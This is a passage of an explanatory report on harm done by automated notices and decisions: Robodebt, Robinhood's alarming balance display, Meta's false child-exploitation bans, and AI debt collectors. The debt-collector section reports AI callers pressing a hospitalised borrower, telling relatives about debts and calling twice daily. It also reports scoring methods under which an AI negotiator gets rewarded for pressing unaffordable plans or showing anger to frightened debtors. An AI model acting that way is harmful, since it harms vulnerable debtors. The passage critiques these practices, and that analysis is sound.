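Other people had no suitable way to respond. Jon Altman, a professor who has studied Indigenous policy, warned that electronic systems couldn't take account of how Indigenous people in dire circumstances live, according to the National Indigenous Times' *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*. The Senate committee also heard about a woman with a brain injury who kept getting automated recovery calls that staff could not stop. A mark on her file would have helped little unless it also stopped the calls.

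Staff were harmed too. One told the Commission of hearing people attempt suicide during calls and of a later diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Suicides among recipients

(In Australia, people can ring Lifeline on 13 11 14 at any hour.)

Two mothers told the Commission that Robodebt had played a part in their sons' suicides. Holmes knew of a third death that "appears to have resulted from a discrepancy letter" in 2017, and was confident there had been others. Services Australia couldn't say how many, and Holmes conceded it was hard to see how anyone could reliably collect that figure.

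Eureka Street called the scheme's impact a factor in at least three suicides, while the BBC's *Robodebt* described at least three suicides "as a result of" the policy. "A factor" is the better wording, because families' testimony is serious evidence that the notices mattered but can't separate their effect from everything else in a person's life. Holmes wrote in one passage as if despair over the scheme fully explained the deaths. This is understandable in a tribute to bereaved families, but it goes beyond the evidence and conflicts with the safe-messaging rule against giving a suicide a single cause.

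Between July 2016 and October 2018, 2,030 people died after receiving a first Robodebt letter. Many online posts say Robodebt killed them, but the figure covers deaths from every cause, and Services Australia did not record the causes. McCutchan rated the claim false. Jane Pirkis, a suicide researcher at the University of Melbourne, told her that about 6,500 people died by suicide nationwide in that period, so Robodebt was unlikely to have caused 2,030 of those deaths, though Pirkis did not doubt that it had led to some.

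Even an exact count of suicides among recipients wouldn't settle the question. DHS sent 925,000 first letters. If each went to a different person, and those people died by suicide at the national rate in a country of about 25 million, the expected number over the whole period would be

6,500 × 0.925 ÷ 25 ≈ 240

or about half that if the letters went out evenly and the count for each person began with her letter. These deaths would have been expected without the scheme. An extra twenty would be hard to tell from chance, and people on benefits may have had a higher risk to begin with. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare recipients with similar people who had not yet received a letter. Pirkis knew of no statistical analysis of suicides that the scheme had caused.

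### Fixing the case and keeping the rule

A man died by suicide in January 2017 while Centrelink was pursuing him for debts. After the press reported his death, senior officials tried to distance the death from the department's processes. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, wrote to the man's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the Commission found this claim wrong and the letter misleading.

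By July 2017, Tudge knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. The departments may have reviewed each case, but the Commission found that the deaths did not lead them to a substantive review of illegal, inaccurate or unfair debts. Tudge did not order a comprehensive review of the scheme either. He denied that he had been indifferent, saying that it was standard practice to investigate every suicide linked to Centrelink and that Centrelink's social workers handled about 5,000 referrals a year for customers at risk of suicide.

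Holmes blamed a culture that cared more about controlling the public story than about whether the scheme was fair or lawful. Reviews of single cases probably make this worse, because reviewers naturally ask whether staff followed the procedure. If the procedure is to average a customer's income when she doesn't reply within 28 days, staff can follow it perfectly and still send her a false debt. The department could also have checked, without waiting for anyone to die, how many of the 5,000 referrals in Tudge's defence came soon after a Robodebt letter.

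Members of the benefit appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt, but DHS corrected only the debt of the person who had appealed and went on averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was not permissible, and officials never had it finalised. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case.

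This stopped working only after the government's top legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, rejected averaging in September 2019. The government settled a second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

The Commission recommended that Services Australia identify tribunal cases with wider legal or policy implications and bring them to senior officials. It made no equivalent recommendation for suicides or other serious harm. That seems a real omission, since the departments had failed to learn from both the tribunal cases and the harm.

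### If the debts had been true

If DHS had obtained exact fortnightly pay from every employer, it would never have contacted the woman who lost her job in December. Better data would have prevented all of the harm to her and everyone like her, including the hours spent searching for payslips and the feeling of being treated as a criminal.

A man who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of a half-year claim and reported none of it would owe A$5,525 under the invented rule above. Even with perfect data, he would have received an unexpected demand for money he had probably spent years earlier. DHS would still have left out the phone number and the calculation, and might have added a penalty without asking why he hadn't reported his pay. If he had moved house, he might have first heard about the debt from a debt collector.

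| Part of the process | Would correct pay data have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| Demands sent to people who owed nothing | Mostly yes |
| Having to find payslips up to five years old | Yes, if DHS got them from employers |
| No phone number and no explanation of the sum | No |
| Automatic penalty | Partly, since some people would owe nothing, but others could still have made an innocent mistake |
| Debt collectors chasing people who never got the letter | No, for those with real debts |
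| Owing money that the person no longer has | No, for those with real debts |

The total harm is difficult to divide among the rows. Per Capita's *Distress amplification* (2023) tried to measure the scheme's effect on recipients' stress, partly with software that rates the emotional tone of text. But distress over a false claim can sound like distress over an impossible process, and many people suffered both.

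Holmes also criticised the treatment of people with real debts. She questioned how many owed enough to justify disrupting their lives years later, and noted that some debts may have cost more to recover than they brought in.

### Recommendations and the government's response

Holmes asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. She said that wherever the government uses such decisions, people should have a clear way to seek a review. Departments should also explain the process in plain language on their websites and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. She also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit these systems for fairness, ease of use and technical faults.

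Publishing Robodebt's rules would probably have exposed the flaw quickly, because anyone who has worked irregular shifts can see that dividing annual income by 26 doesn't show what a person earned in each fortnight.

Holmes recommended that Services Australia avoid language in its notices that adds to shame, and offer help online, by phone and in person. The agency should consult welfare groups about who might struggle with a new compliance programme, and provide more face-to-face help and more social workers. It should normally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it. Holmes also wanted to restore a six-year limit on court action to recover benefit debts.

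According to Services Australia, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. The Commission's list also has an unnumbered 57th item, which would repeal a section of the freedom of information law and make it harder to keep a document secret merely by calling it a Cabinet document. The government's count apparently leaves this item out, although the scheme began with a misleading Cabinet proposal.

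Acceptance in principle is a weak commitment, particularly to recommendations that only ask the government to "consider" something. Progress on officials' conduct has been firmer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman. The evidence on automated decisions is less reassuring. The *Carney Public Lecture 2025* (2026), published in the *Sydney Law Review*, describes welfare decisions as now happening at "warp speed and massive scale", and finds that some of Robodebt's problems have recurred in a compliance system for benefit recipients that the government had yet to fix.

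### Compensation

The government settled the first class action in November 2020 for A$112 million, separate from the refunds. Lawyers later challenged that settlement because it hadn't accounted for what the Royal Commission uncovered. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million, the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each.

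If Centrelink counted a payment like this as income, it could cut the person's benefit. The government therefore planned to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the bill in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported in August that the company that funded the class action had gone to the appeals court over its own payout.

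Holmes pointed bereaved families to an existing scheme for people harmed by defective administration, and did not recommend a general compensation scheme for them. Each family therefore has to make its own case to the government.

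## Misleading alerts and false accusations sent by companies

Robodebt sent people demands for money they did not owe. A company can also frighten a customer with a figure that its own records support, if she takes it to mean something else, or accuse her of something shameful without asking for any money. A customer of the American share-trading app Robinhood saw a misleading figure of this kind in 2020. In 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users reported false accusations of child sexual exploitation. (In the US, people can call or text 988 at any hour.)

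### How a small bet can look like a huge debt

In June 2020, Alex Kearns, a 20-year-old student who had been trading options, saw a balance of about minus $730,000 in his Robinhood account. He died by suicide soon afterwards. Understanding that figure requires some knowledge of how options work.

A *put option* gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date. If the owner uses it, the seller of the option must buy the share at that price. In a *put spread*, a trader sells puts with one fixed price and buys the same number with a slightly lower fixed price. The puts she buys limit her losses on the ones she sells.

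Suppose a woman has $5,000 in her account. She sells puts on 1,000 shares at $100 and buys puts on 1,000 of the same shares at $98. (This example ignores what the options themselves cost.) The share price falls, and the owner of the $100 puts uses them early. Brokers call this *early assignment*. She has to buy the shares, which leaves her cash balance at

$5,000 − 1,000 × $100 = −$95,000

But she now owns 1,000 shares, and her own puts let her sell them for $98 each, however low the market price goes:

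−$95,000 + 1,000 × $98 = $3,000

The customer has lost $2,000, the most this trade could cost her. The minus $95,000 is a real entry in the broker's records, because somebody had to pay for the shares, but she will never have to pay it herself. The second half of the trade may not go through until the next trading day, so she could see the negative figure all night.

### Emails through the night

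Kearns's parents and sister sued Robinhood in February 2021. Most of the timeline below comes from their *Complaint* (2021), which gives the family's version of events. The last row comes from CBS News' *Former Robinhood workers detail complaints about customer service*, which also reports that Kearns emailed the company three times and received only automated responses.

| When | Message |
|---|---|
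| 11 June, 11:01 p.m. | Robinhood emails Kearns that it has restricted his account |
| 11:12 p.m. | Robinhood emails that he must buy the shares linked to the puts he sold |
| Soon afterwards | He asks whether the puts he bought will cover this, and gets an automatic reply with a case number and a warning about delays |
| 12 June, 3:26 a.m. | Robinhood demands $178,612.73 by 17 June in an email headed "Immediate Action Required" |
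| 7:16 a.m. | He writes that his puts should have covered the purchase, and gets another automatic reply with a new case number |
| Before the market opens | He writes a third time |
| More than a day later | Robinhood sends an automated email suggesting that he owes nothing |

Kearns died before the last email arrived.

According to his family, he had about $16,000 in the account and understood that the most he could lose on the trade was less than $10,000. His first email asked a yes-or-no question, and his family says the answer was yes. Robinhood had records of both halves of the trade, so its software could probably have included that answer in the 11:12 email. An automatic reply with a case number only confirms that a message has arrived, which is fine for a forgotten password but doesn't help someone who thinks he has just lost $730,000.

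The demand sent at 3:26 a.m. called for immediate action, although the deadline was five days away and he could do little at that hour. It also included a second large sum with no obvious connection to the first.

People close to Robinhood told CBS News that the company closed its phone line because it couldn't keep up with the calls. Keeping the line open might not have been enough, since six former customer service workers said Robinhood's licensed brokers were rarely available to help. One explained that staff without a licence could not legally give financial advice, so she had to "basically put you off".

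The $730,000 may not even have been recorded correctly. The family believed that Kearns had to buy 2,400 shares at $155, which comes to $372,000, about half the figure he saw. If they were right, the display was inaccurate as well as misleading. But $372,000 could easily have frightened him too, since it was more than twenty times what he had in the account.

### What regulators found and what the family alleged

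The family accused Robinhood of wrongful death, negligent infliction of emotional distress and unfair business practices, but no court ruled on these claims. The two sides settled in late May 2021 on undisclosed terms, and the case ended on 21 June, according to Egan (2021) in *Robinhood settles lawsuit over 20-year-old trader who died by suicide*.

Nine days later FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, ordered Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and restitution, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. It found "systemic supervisory failures" and said the company had given customers "false or misleading information". It also found that Robinhood's algorithms often approved people for options trading based on "inconsistent or illogical information". FINRA cited Kearns's death in the settlement, but its finding that Robinhood misled customers does not establish why he died.

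Robinhood neither admitted nor denied FINRA's charges. It did the same in 2023, when state regulators found that it had lacked "a reasonably designed system for dealing with customer inquiries", according to California's financial regulator, the DFPI (2023).

The emails are good evidence that Robinhood's messages alarmed Kearns and that he misunderstood his position in a way the company could have corrected, so the messages are a plausible trigger for his death. His parents believe he would still be alive if someone had answered him. They may be right, but one night's emails can't show everything that was going on in his life. Robinhood had good reason to fix the messages regardless, because other customers with similar trades could have seen the same kind of figure and got the same automatic reply.

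Robinhood said his death had "devastated" the company, and it made several changes. *Robinhood sued by parents of trader who killed himself* (Pettersson, 2021) reports that the company added guidance on early assignment, changed how it displays the amount a customer can spend, and revised its criteria for options trading. It also began to escalate emails asking for help with early assignment, according to Banking Dive. In December 2020 it added live voice support for customers with an open or recently expired options position. By February 2021 it had tripled its support team, but customers still had no number to call and had to request a callback. The new guidance and display are probably the most useful changes, since they can prevent the misunderstanding.

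### Bans for child sexual exploitation

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook. The AI Incident Database records the notice sent to one of them, a children's intensive care nurse in California. According to the notice, her account or how she used it broke Instagram's rules "on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity", an accusation she called "vile".

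That wording covers a very wide range of conduct, so someone who shared abuse images and someone whose beach photo was misclassified could receive the same message. More than 500 users contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One of them, a 21-year-old woman from Texas, never learned which post had supposedly broken the rule. She wondered whether it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops.

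In July, Meta announced that it had taken down 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. According to BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*, a South Korean lawmaker said Meta Korea had described a global crackdown. Also in July, Meta changed its rules so that it could disable an account for liking or saving such material (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). The change may have led to more mistakes, but it can't explain earlier ones, such as the ban on a former teacher from London in May.

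### Appeals that took a minute or months

Diego Urbina, then 19, appealed his ban and received a refusal in less than a minute, according to ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025). A Calgary DJ who expected an answer within two days told CTV News he had heard nothing after about 130 days.

The London teacher spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked his account and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and restored the account, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case. Human review didn't guarantee the right decision. A moderator who sees the same flagged material and the same label as the software, with no explanation from the user, may well repeat the software's mistake.

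Banned users often had more success when a reporter emailed the company than when they appealed. When ABC7 News asked Meta about three banned users, the company said it had removed two of their accounts "in error". It upheld the third ban without explaining why, so a user's complaint alone doesn't show that Meta made a mistake.

Meta also told the station that it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in mistakes. That could be true even if many people were falsely accused. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, removing 635,000 accounts would mean 6,350 wrongful bans, and each further crackdown would add more even if the rate stayed the same.

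### Harm through shame

Some of these users lost business, but the accusation also hurt people who had no money at stake. The teacher felt deeply isolated and worried that the police would "knock on the door". That fear was plausible because technology companies report many users to law enforcement on suspicion of child exploitation, according to MyNorthwest's *Meta apologizes after mistaken child exploitation flag shuts down woman's business accounts*.

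Someone whom Instagram has accused of exploiting children may not dare to ask a friend for help, as she could with an unexpected bill, because she would have to repeat the accusation. Gladstone and colleagues' work on debt suggests that shame makes people hide, and shame seems likely to have a similar effect here.

A ban can also separate people from those who support them. Meta banned a man with stage four lung cancer under its cybersecurity rules, cutting him off from his Facebook support groups for 12 days before reinstating him. He called the groups "my lifeline". In O'Connor and Kirtley's model, entrapment is more likely to lead to suicidal thoughts when people have little support. The users in these reports described extreme stress, isolation and fear, but not suicidality, so the risk of suicide from such bans is inferred from psychological research.

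A good explanation could have removed much of the fear that Robinhood's messages caused, but it would not have helped the nurse, because the accusation itself was the problem. Even withdrawing an accusation doesn't undo the harm of expecting the police for weeks. When Instagram restored the accounts of a woman named Riley, it confirmed that she had followed the rules and apologised for the mistake. It also said it was sorry that "you weren't able to use Instagram for a while", which implied that losing access was the main harm.

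### Later changes at Meta

In February 2026, *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) described complaints from four more users. One mother said she had lost contact with a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

In March, Meta announced that AI would play a larger part in bans and appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. A Meta spokesman said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned the five users whose cases the New York Times had raised. One of the five users, who ran a community group, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents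 and complained to a regulator, but got the accounts back only when the newspaper intervened.

Fewer mistakes would be an improvement, but a wrongly deleted joke and a false accusation of child exploitation count equally in a total of all mistakes. The total also doesn't show how easily people can get an error corrected.

In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, considered a permanent account ban for the first time. The Board received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. It upheld the ban, which concerned threats against a journalist, and made no formal recommendations. However, it said an appeal is not effective if it repeats the same automated process on the same information. It wants users to be able to explain themselves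 in writing and people to review unclear cases.

Meta welcomed the decision, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. In October, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the company was still banning accounts without giving clear reasons.

### Whether fast messages have to sound final

Companies can reasonably object that they need to act quickly. A broker that waits while prices move may lose money it has lent, and a platform that waits may leave abuse material online. Meta reported removing 36 million pieces of content that exploited children and 4 million accounts in one year, according to The Wire (2026). The Oversight Board also criticised Meta for acting too slowly in the journalist's case, because it removed the threats only after she complained to employees she knew.

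This is a good reason to restrict an account quickly, but not to announce a conclusion before anyone has checked it. Meta could hide an account within seconds and write, "Our software flagged something on your account. We have hidden your account while we check, and we will reply by Friday." A real offender would lose access just as fast. The message would alert him that Meta had noticed something, but so would a final ban.

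Provisional wording has to be true, though. If nobody checks, or Friday passes without an answer, it only prolongs the fear. Reviewing each of those 4 million accounts for ten minutes would take about 667,000 hours, or roughly 370 people working 1,800 hours a year. That is a lot of distressing work, but a company of Meta's size could afford it, and it could start with the people who appeal. Careful wording also can't remove all the shame, because users need to know what they're accused of before they can respond.

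Robinhood already had most of the facts, so it needed to explain more rather than hedge. A broker could write to the woman in the invented example, "You have had to buy 1,000 shares. The puts you hold cover them. Your balance will look very negative until both trades go through, but the most you can lose is $2,000." If she had to do anything to complete the sale, the email should tell her what and by when. Software could send this as quickly as a bare figure. The demand for $178,612.73 was less urgent, and Robinhood could have held it until morning, when someone might have been there to answer questions.

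## AI debt collectors

An AI debt collector calls or texts someone who is behind on a payment, replies at once to what they say, and tries to get them to promise to pay. Robinhood and Meta, by contrast, mostly sent messages and left the replies in a queue. An immediate reply could help a person who only wants to know what she owes. But someone who has lost her job or is thinking about suicide may tell the software before she tells anyone else. Researchers have measured how much money AI callers collect, but they know very little about how the calls affect the people who answer.

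### From account record to hand-over

An AI collector starts with an account record that holds the person's name, phone number, debt and days overdue. A rule determines whom it calls and when. When someone answers, speech recognition turns their words into text, a model interprets the text, and a synthetic voice speaks the reply. An AI collector that uses text messages works the same way without the speech steps.

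*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI callers that a large Chinese online lender introduced in 2018. The caller checks the borrower's name, tells her how much she owes and asks her to pay within two hours. It then sorts her reply into one of seven types: agreeing to pay, asking for more time, refusing or being unable to pay, denying the debt, saying she has already paid, saying she has set up automatic payment, or asking a question. The script has answers for each type. If she promises to pay, the system records the promise and pauses collection. At the end of the call, it may warn her again about the consequences of not paying.

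Some replies from AI debt collectors are hard on people in trouble. When a borrower says she is in hospital, the AI replies "Sorry to hear that" and then asks her to pay now. If her sister answers the phone, the AI tells the sister about the overdue bill and asks her to pass on the message.

When a borrower says she has already paid, the AI collector tells her that the records still show a balance, that the company will check again and that she can look in the app. This is fine if she paid that morning and the records are a few hours behind. But if the company has failed to record that she settled the debt, the next call will start from the same wrong record unless somebody corrects it.

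Newer systems use large language models, which don't need a ready-made answer for every type of reply, but some developers still restrict what the models can say. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai calling agent that speaks only sentences from an approved catalogue. It must confirm that it has reached the debtor before it mentions the debt, so it couldn't tell a relative who answered the phone. The researchers trained it on 2,506 conversations that followed 297 different procedures, then tested it on four procedures it hadn't seen. Outsiders can check a catalogue in advance, as they can a template, but the model can still pick the wrong sentence.

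The share of collection calls that AI now makes is hard to estimate. The Chinese lender's records cover more than 22 million overdue debts from 2021 and 2022, and AI handled nearly all of the smallest debts owed by borrowers who had been late before. Elsewhere, the evidence for 2026 is mostly press reports. *Искусственный интеллект стал коллектором* (Рудич, 2026) reported in June that American collectors were actively adopting AI voice bots, and *Θέλετε να πληρώσετε σήμερα;* (ΤΣΑΒАЛОΣ, 2026) told Greek readers later that month that AI was taking over collection calls.

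### Debts just above and below 300 yuan

The lender gave AI and people different kinds of debt to collect, so comparing their overall results would be unfair. But the lender's rules allowed Choi and colleagues to make two better comparisons.

The first uses a cut-off. When borrowers with earlier late payments fell behind again, the lender permanently assigned AI callers to nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay. Human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so if repayment jumps at the cut-off, the type of caller is probably the reason. Choi and colleagues applied this method, called *regression discontinuity*, to about a million debts of between 100 and 500 yuan. They found no jump at the cut-off in borrowers' age, gender, education or credit scores.

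The measure was the share of the overdue amount that the lender had collected, discounted at 24% a year, so a payment of 100 yuan that arrives four weeks later counts as about 98. After 30 days, AI callers had collected 73% and human callers 82%. After a year, the figures were 83% and 88%. The gap in the first few days understates the difference between AI and human callers, because AI also made the early calls about most of the debts just above the cut-off.

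### Four days of AI calls

The second comparison is a randomised trial of 147,424 larger debts, all owed by people who were late for the second time. AI callers handled half of the debts from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over on the sixth. Human callers handled the other half throughout.

| Days after the due date | Collected by AI, then humans | Collected by humans throughout | Gap in percentage points |
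|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 8.8 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 12.1 |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 0.8 |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 0.7 |

Human callers closed most of the gap within days, but a small part of it remained a year later. Borrowers who had first heard from AI were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth.

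Borrowers were less likely to promise an AI caller that they would pay, and they seem to find such a promise easier to break, which may explain part of the early gap. In the first call they answered, 44% of borrowers called by an AI promised to pay, compared with 65% of those called by a person. Among those who promised, 34% of the AI group paid something that day, compared with 54% of the group called by a person.

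Choi and colleagues think AI calls alienated borrowers from the lender. To check whether any weak start would have the same lasting effect, they looked at borrowers whose first human call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced caller. These borrowers paid slightly less on the first day but caught up soon after. But these callers still collected far more than the AI did, so, as the researchers acknowledge, an equally ineffective person might have done the same lasting damage.

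The "alienation" explanation is also a guess, because nobody asked the borrowers how they felt. Some may instead have learned from a weak first call that paying late had few consequences.

### How people collected more

The human callers were not necessarily kinder. On the first day of calls, they rang each borrower about six times, while the AI rang about five times. In one day, either could use up most of the seven calls allowed per week in the United States.

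Human callers also put more pressure on borrowers through their families and colleagues. The lender asks every borrower to name two "emergency contacts", who have no legal duty to pay. By the fifteenth day, about a third of human calls about debts just above the cut-off went to these contacts, compared with 2% of AI calls about debts just below it. Calls to contacts were rare on the first day, so they don't explain the gap then, but they probably contributed later. In the randomised trial, before the lender stopped early calls to emergency contacts in April 2022, AI was 13.3 points behind after four days. After the change, it was 9.4 points behind. A borrower who is ashamed of her debt might well prefer to be called by AI, even though it collects less.

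The AI called people with small debts almost twice a day until they paid, for up to a year after the due date. By then, human callers were calling much less. Someone who didn't pay all year would have received roughly 700 attempted calls about a debt that started at $42 or less. Most calls probably went unanswered, but a phone that rings twice a day for a year is still a burden. Paying people to make that many calls would have been far too expensive.

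The lender in the study assigned borrowers to human callers at random, and callers who habitually rang more often did not reliably collect more on the first day. Calls closer together did bring in slightly more. Random assignment made the groups of borrowers comparable, but the most frequent callers rang only about 5% more often than the least frequent, so the study can't show what would happen if a lender halved its calls.

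### Old technology and missing measurements

The AI callers in these experiments predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Choi and colleagues compared six versions that the lender used between April 2021 and the end of 2022, the last of which was in full use by October 2022. The software followed scripts, and borrowers could easily tell that the voice was synthetic. A caller built on a 2026 language model could hold a longer conversation and sound much more like a person, so the repayment gap may well be smaller now.

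It might not disappear, though. An improved version in 2021 raised collections over the first five days by 3 percentage points, but the researchers found no sign that it reduced the lasting damage. They also suggest people may object to a machine because it is a machine, however well it talks.

Lenders can gain from using AI even if it collects less than people do, because it saves callers' pay. Once Choi and colleagues subtracted that pay, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human callers on debts of around 300 yuan ($42) after about eight months. AI still did worse when they gave larger debts more weight. These estimates leave out the costs of hiring and managing callers and of building the software. The results make small debts the obvious ones to automate, but someone who can't pay $42 may be in worse trouble than someone who is late with $1,000.

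The researchers recorded payments, promises, and the number and length of calls, but not distress or suicidality. Lower repayment doesn't measure either, because a borrower might ignore an AI caller that doesn't frighten her, or feel worse after the call and still not pay. Since the lender had already assigned the callers at random, a short questionnaire for a sample of borrowers in each group could have compared their distress.

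### Less shame and less empathy

*AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,514 people in eleven European countries that compared communication from a human collector with communication through AI. Participants said they felt more empathy with human contact, but also more stigma. They considered human collectors fairer and AI more efficient, and were more inclined to return a human collector's cooperation. Their level of trust did not differ between the two.

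The result on stigma fits the research on shame and unopened letters. A woman who hides from her creditors because she can't bear another person knowing about her debt may find it easier to type her income into a chat window. But if she has just been bereaved, she may need empathy, and the experiment suggests that she would get less of it from AI. A sender could let her choose between AI and a person, which would be better than deciding for everyone based on an average.

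There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. Participants judged scenarios, and imagining a call about a debt is much less frightening than getting one when the rent is due. The researchers also work at PAIR Finance, a German company that uses AI to collect debts, so they have a commercial interest in the results. The findings may still be right, and those on fairness and empathy are unfavorable to AI. But the conclusion that AI can reduce stigma without reducing trust favors the company's business, and an independent test with real debtors would be much more persuasive.

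Whether an AI caller reduces stigma also depends on what it does. The Chinese AI told relatives about the debt and threatened to contact colleagues, which would be no less humiliating coming from a synthetic voice.

### How researchers score negotiating systems

The goal set for a language model that negotiates shapes what it learns to say. Two of the main research projects on debt negotiation have authors at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Both include something about the debtor in their scores, but give it a limited role.

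Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models*, had models play both creditor and debtor and scored the results on 13 metrics, none of which measures distress. Two metrics cover the quality of the conversation, two the amount recovered and three the speed of repayment. Another three cover the debtor's financial health, such as how many days the debtor would spend in the worst financial band. The three summary scores are a creditor's recovery index, a debtor's health index and a comprehensive index that combines them.

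Wang and colleagues describe the comprehensive index as a harmonic mean, a kind of average that falls sharply when either part is low. But the scores in their main comparison of models fit a formula that gives the creditor four times as much weight:

1 ÷ comprehensive index = 0.8 ÷ creditor's index + 0.2 ÷ debtor's index

Which model ranks higher depends on how the index weights the creditor and debtor scores. GPT-4o scored 0.844 for the creditor and 0.580 for the debtor, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, scored 0.732 and 0.793. GPT-4o leads on the published index, 0.774 to 0.743, but with equal weights it would trail by about 0.69 to 0.76.

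The researchers then added planning and judging steps to improve the small model's negotiating. A lender that looked only at the comprehensive score would see an improvement, from 0.737 to 0.783, but the debtor's index fell from 0.793 to 0.525 and the simulated debtors spent more than twice as many days in the worst financial band. The scores in this comparison are consistent with an even heavier weight on the creditor, about nine-tenths.

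*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how a debtor feels. Its test, DebtBench, contains 11,000 invented debtors based on patterns in 1,000 real conversations. A language model plays the debtor, who may be anxious, evasive or angry, and the researchers score the collector on nine measures. Four measures cover success and money, two cover whether the debtor can afford the agreement, and three cover the debtor's experience. The "emotion support" measure, one of the last three, takes into account how upset the debtor is at the end.

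They also trained their own collector, DebtGPT. During training, the system drafts several replies, simulates how the conversation would continue after the best ones and learns to prefer those that lead to a higher reward:

reward = w₁ × value of the agreement to the creditor + w₂ × debtor's experience

The w's are weights that the developers choose. Rewarding the debtor's experience as well as money is an advance on rewarding money alone. DebtGPT reached agreement in 84% of test conversations, compared with 73% for the model it started from, and its emotion support score rose slightly, from 6.37 to 6.56 out of 10. But because the reward is a sum, more money can offset a worse experience. An average score can also hide a few terrible conversations, which matter most for at-risk people.

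Another language model produces the scores, which is a further problem. The researchers compared its ratings of 200 conversations with those of five people with experience in finance, and most were fairly close. They did not compare the model's ratings with those of people who had been in debt.

Yang and colleagues class some debtors as "helpless". Across all the models, these debtors agreed to a plan 80% of the time, compared with 65% for debtors overall. About 9% of their plans failed the test of long-term affordability, compared with 5% overall, yet the judge rated their satisfaction above average. A collector could apparently get a good score for being pleasant to a debtor who was agreeing to payments she couldn't keep up.

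Both projects treat generosity as a weakness in language models. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an unemployed man asks for easier terms. The original model offers a 20% discount, with 15% of the rest due within two weeks and the remainder over a year. DebtGPT offers no discount, with 20% due up front. On a hypothetical debt of 10,000 yuan, ignoring interest, he would pay 1,200 yuan at first and then about 567 a month under the first plan, compared with 2,000 and about 667 under the second. The researchers call the second plan the better deal. It is better for the lender, which has a legitimate interest in getting its money back, but probably not for a man with no job.

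A third project goes further by giving the collector a strategy for emotions. *EQ-Negotiator* (Liu, Long and Brintrup, 2025) describes an early version of the system now known as EmoDebt. The system labels each of the client's messages with an emotion and chooses a tone for the reply. If four of the client's last five messages are negative, it switches to a different method that can choose a negative tone for the collector. The aim is to let the collector show "measured anger" at persistent bad behaviour instead of endlessly soothing the client.

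The switch counts sadness and fear as negative, along with anger and disgust, so a frightened person could trigger the same method as an abusive one. The researchers tested how accurately the software recognised emotions and showed how its tone changed in simulated conversations. They did not measure its effect on anyone in debt. They also cite a study of real collection calls in which strategies that evoked happiness or fear sped up repayment. A system that learns only from repayment could also learn that fear speeds it up, which is a strong reason to change what the system learns from.

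### When a debtor mentions suicide

(In the UK and Ireland, Samaritans answer calls on 116 123 at any hour. In the US, people can call or text 988.)

In the 2017 survey that Bond cites, one in three frontline collectors had heard someone disclose suicidal thoughts in the past year. As a rough guide, an AI system that did the work of 300 such collectors would hear at least 100 disclosures a year if people disclosed them as readily to it. People might tell a machine less, or they might tell it more because they feel less judged, but a large lender should expect disclosures in either case.

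British collections staff can learn a five-step response called BLAKE, which doesn't include asking for money. They *breathe* to steady themselves, *listen* to the customer, and *ask* questions to understand how much danger the customer is in. They then help *keep* the customer safe, which may mean bringing in the emergency services or a crisis line, and *end* the call by going over what will happen next.

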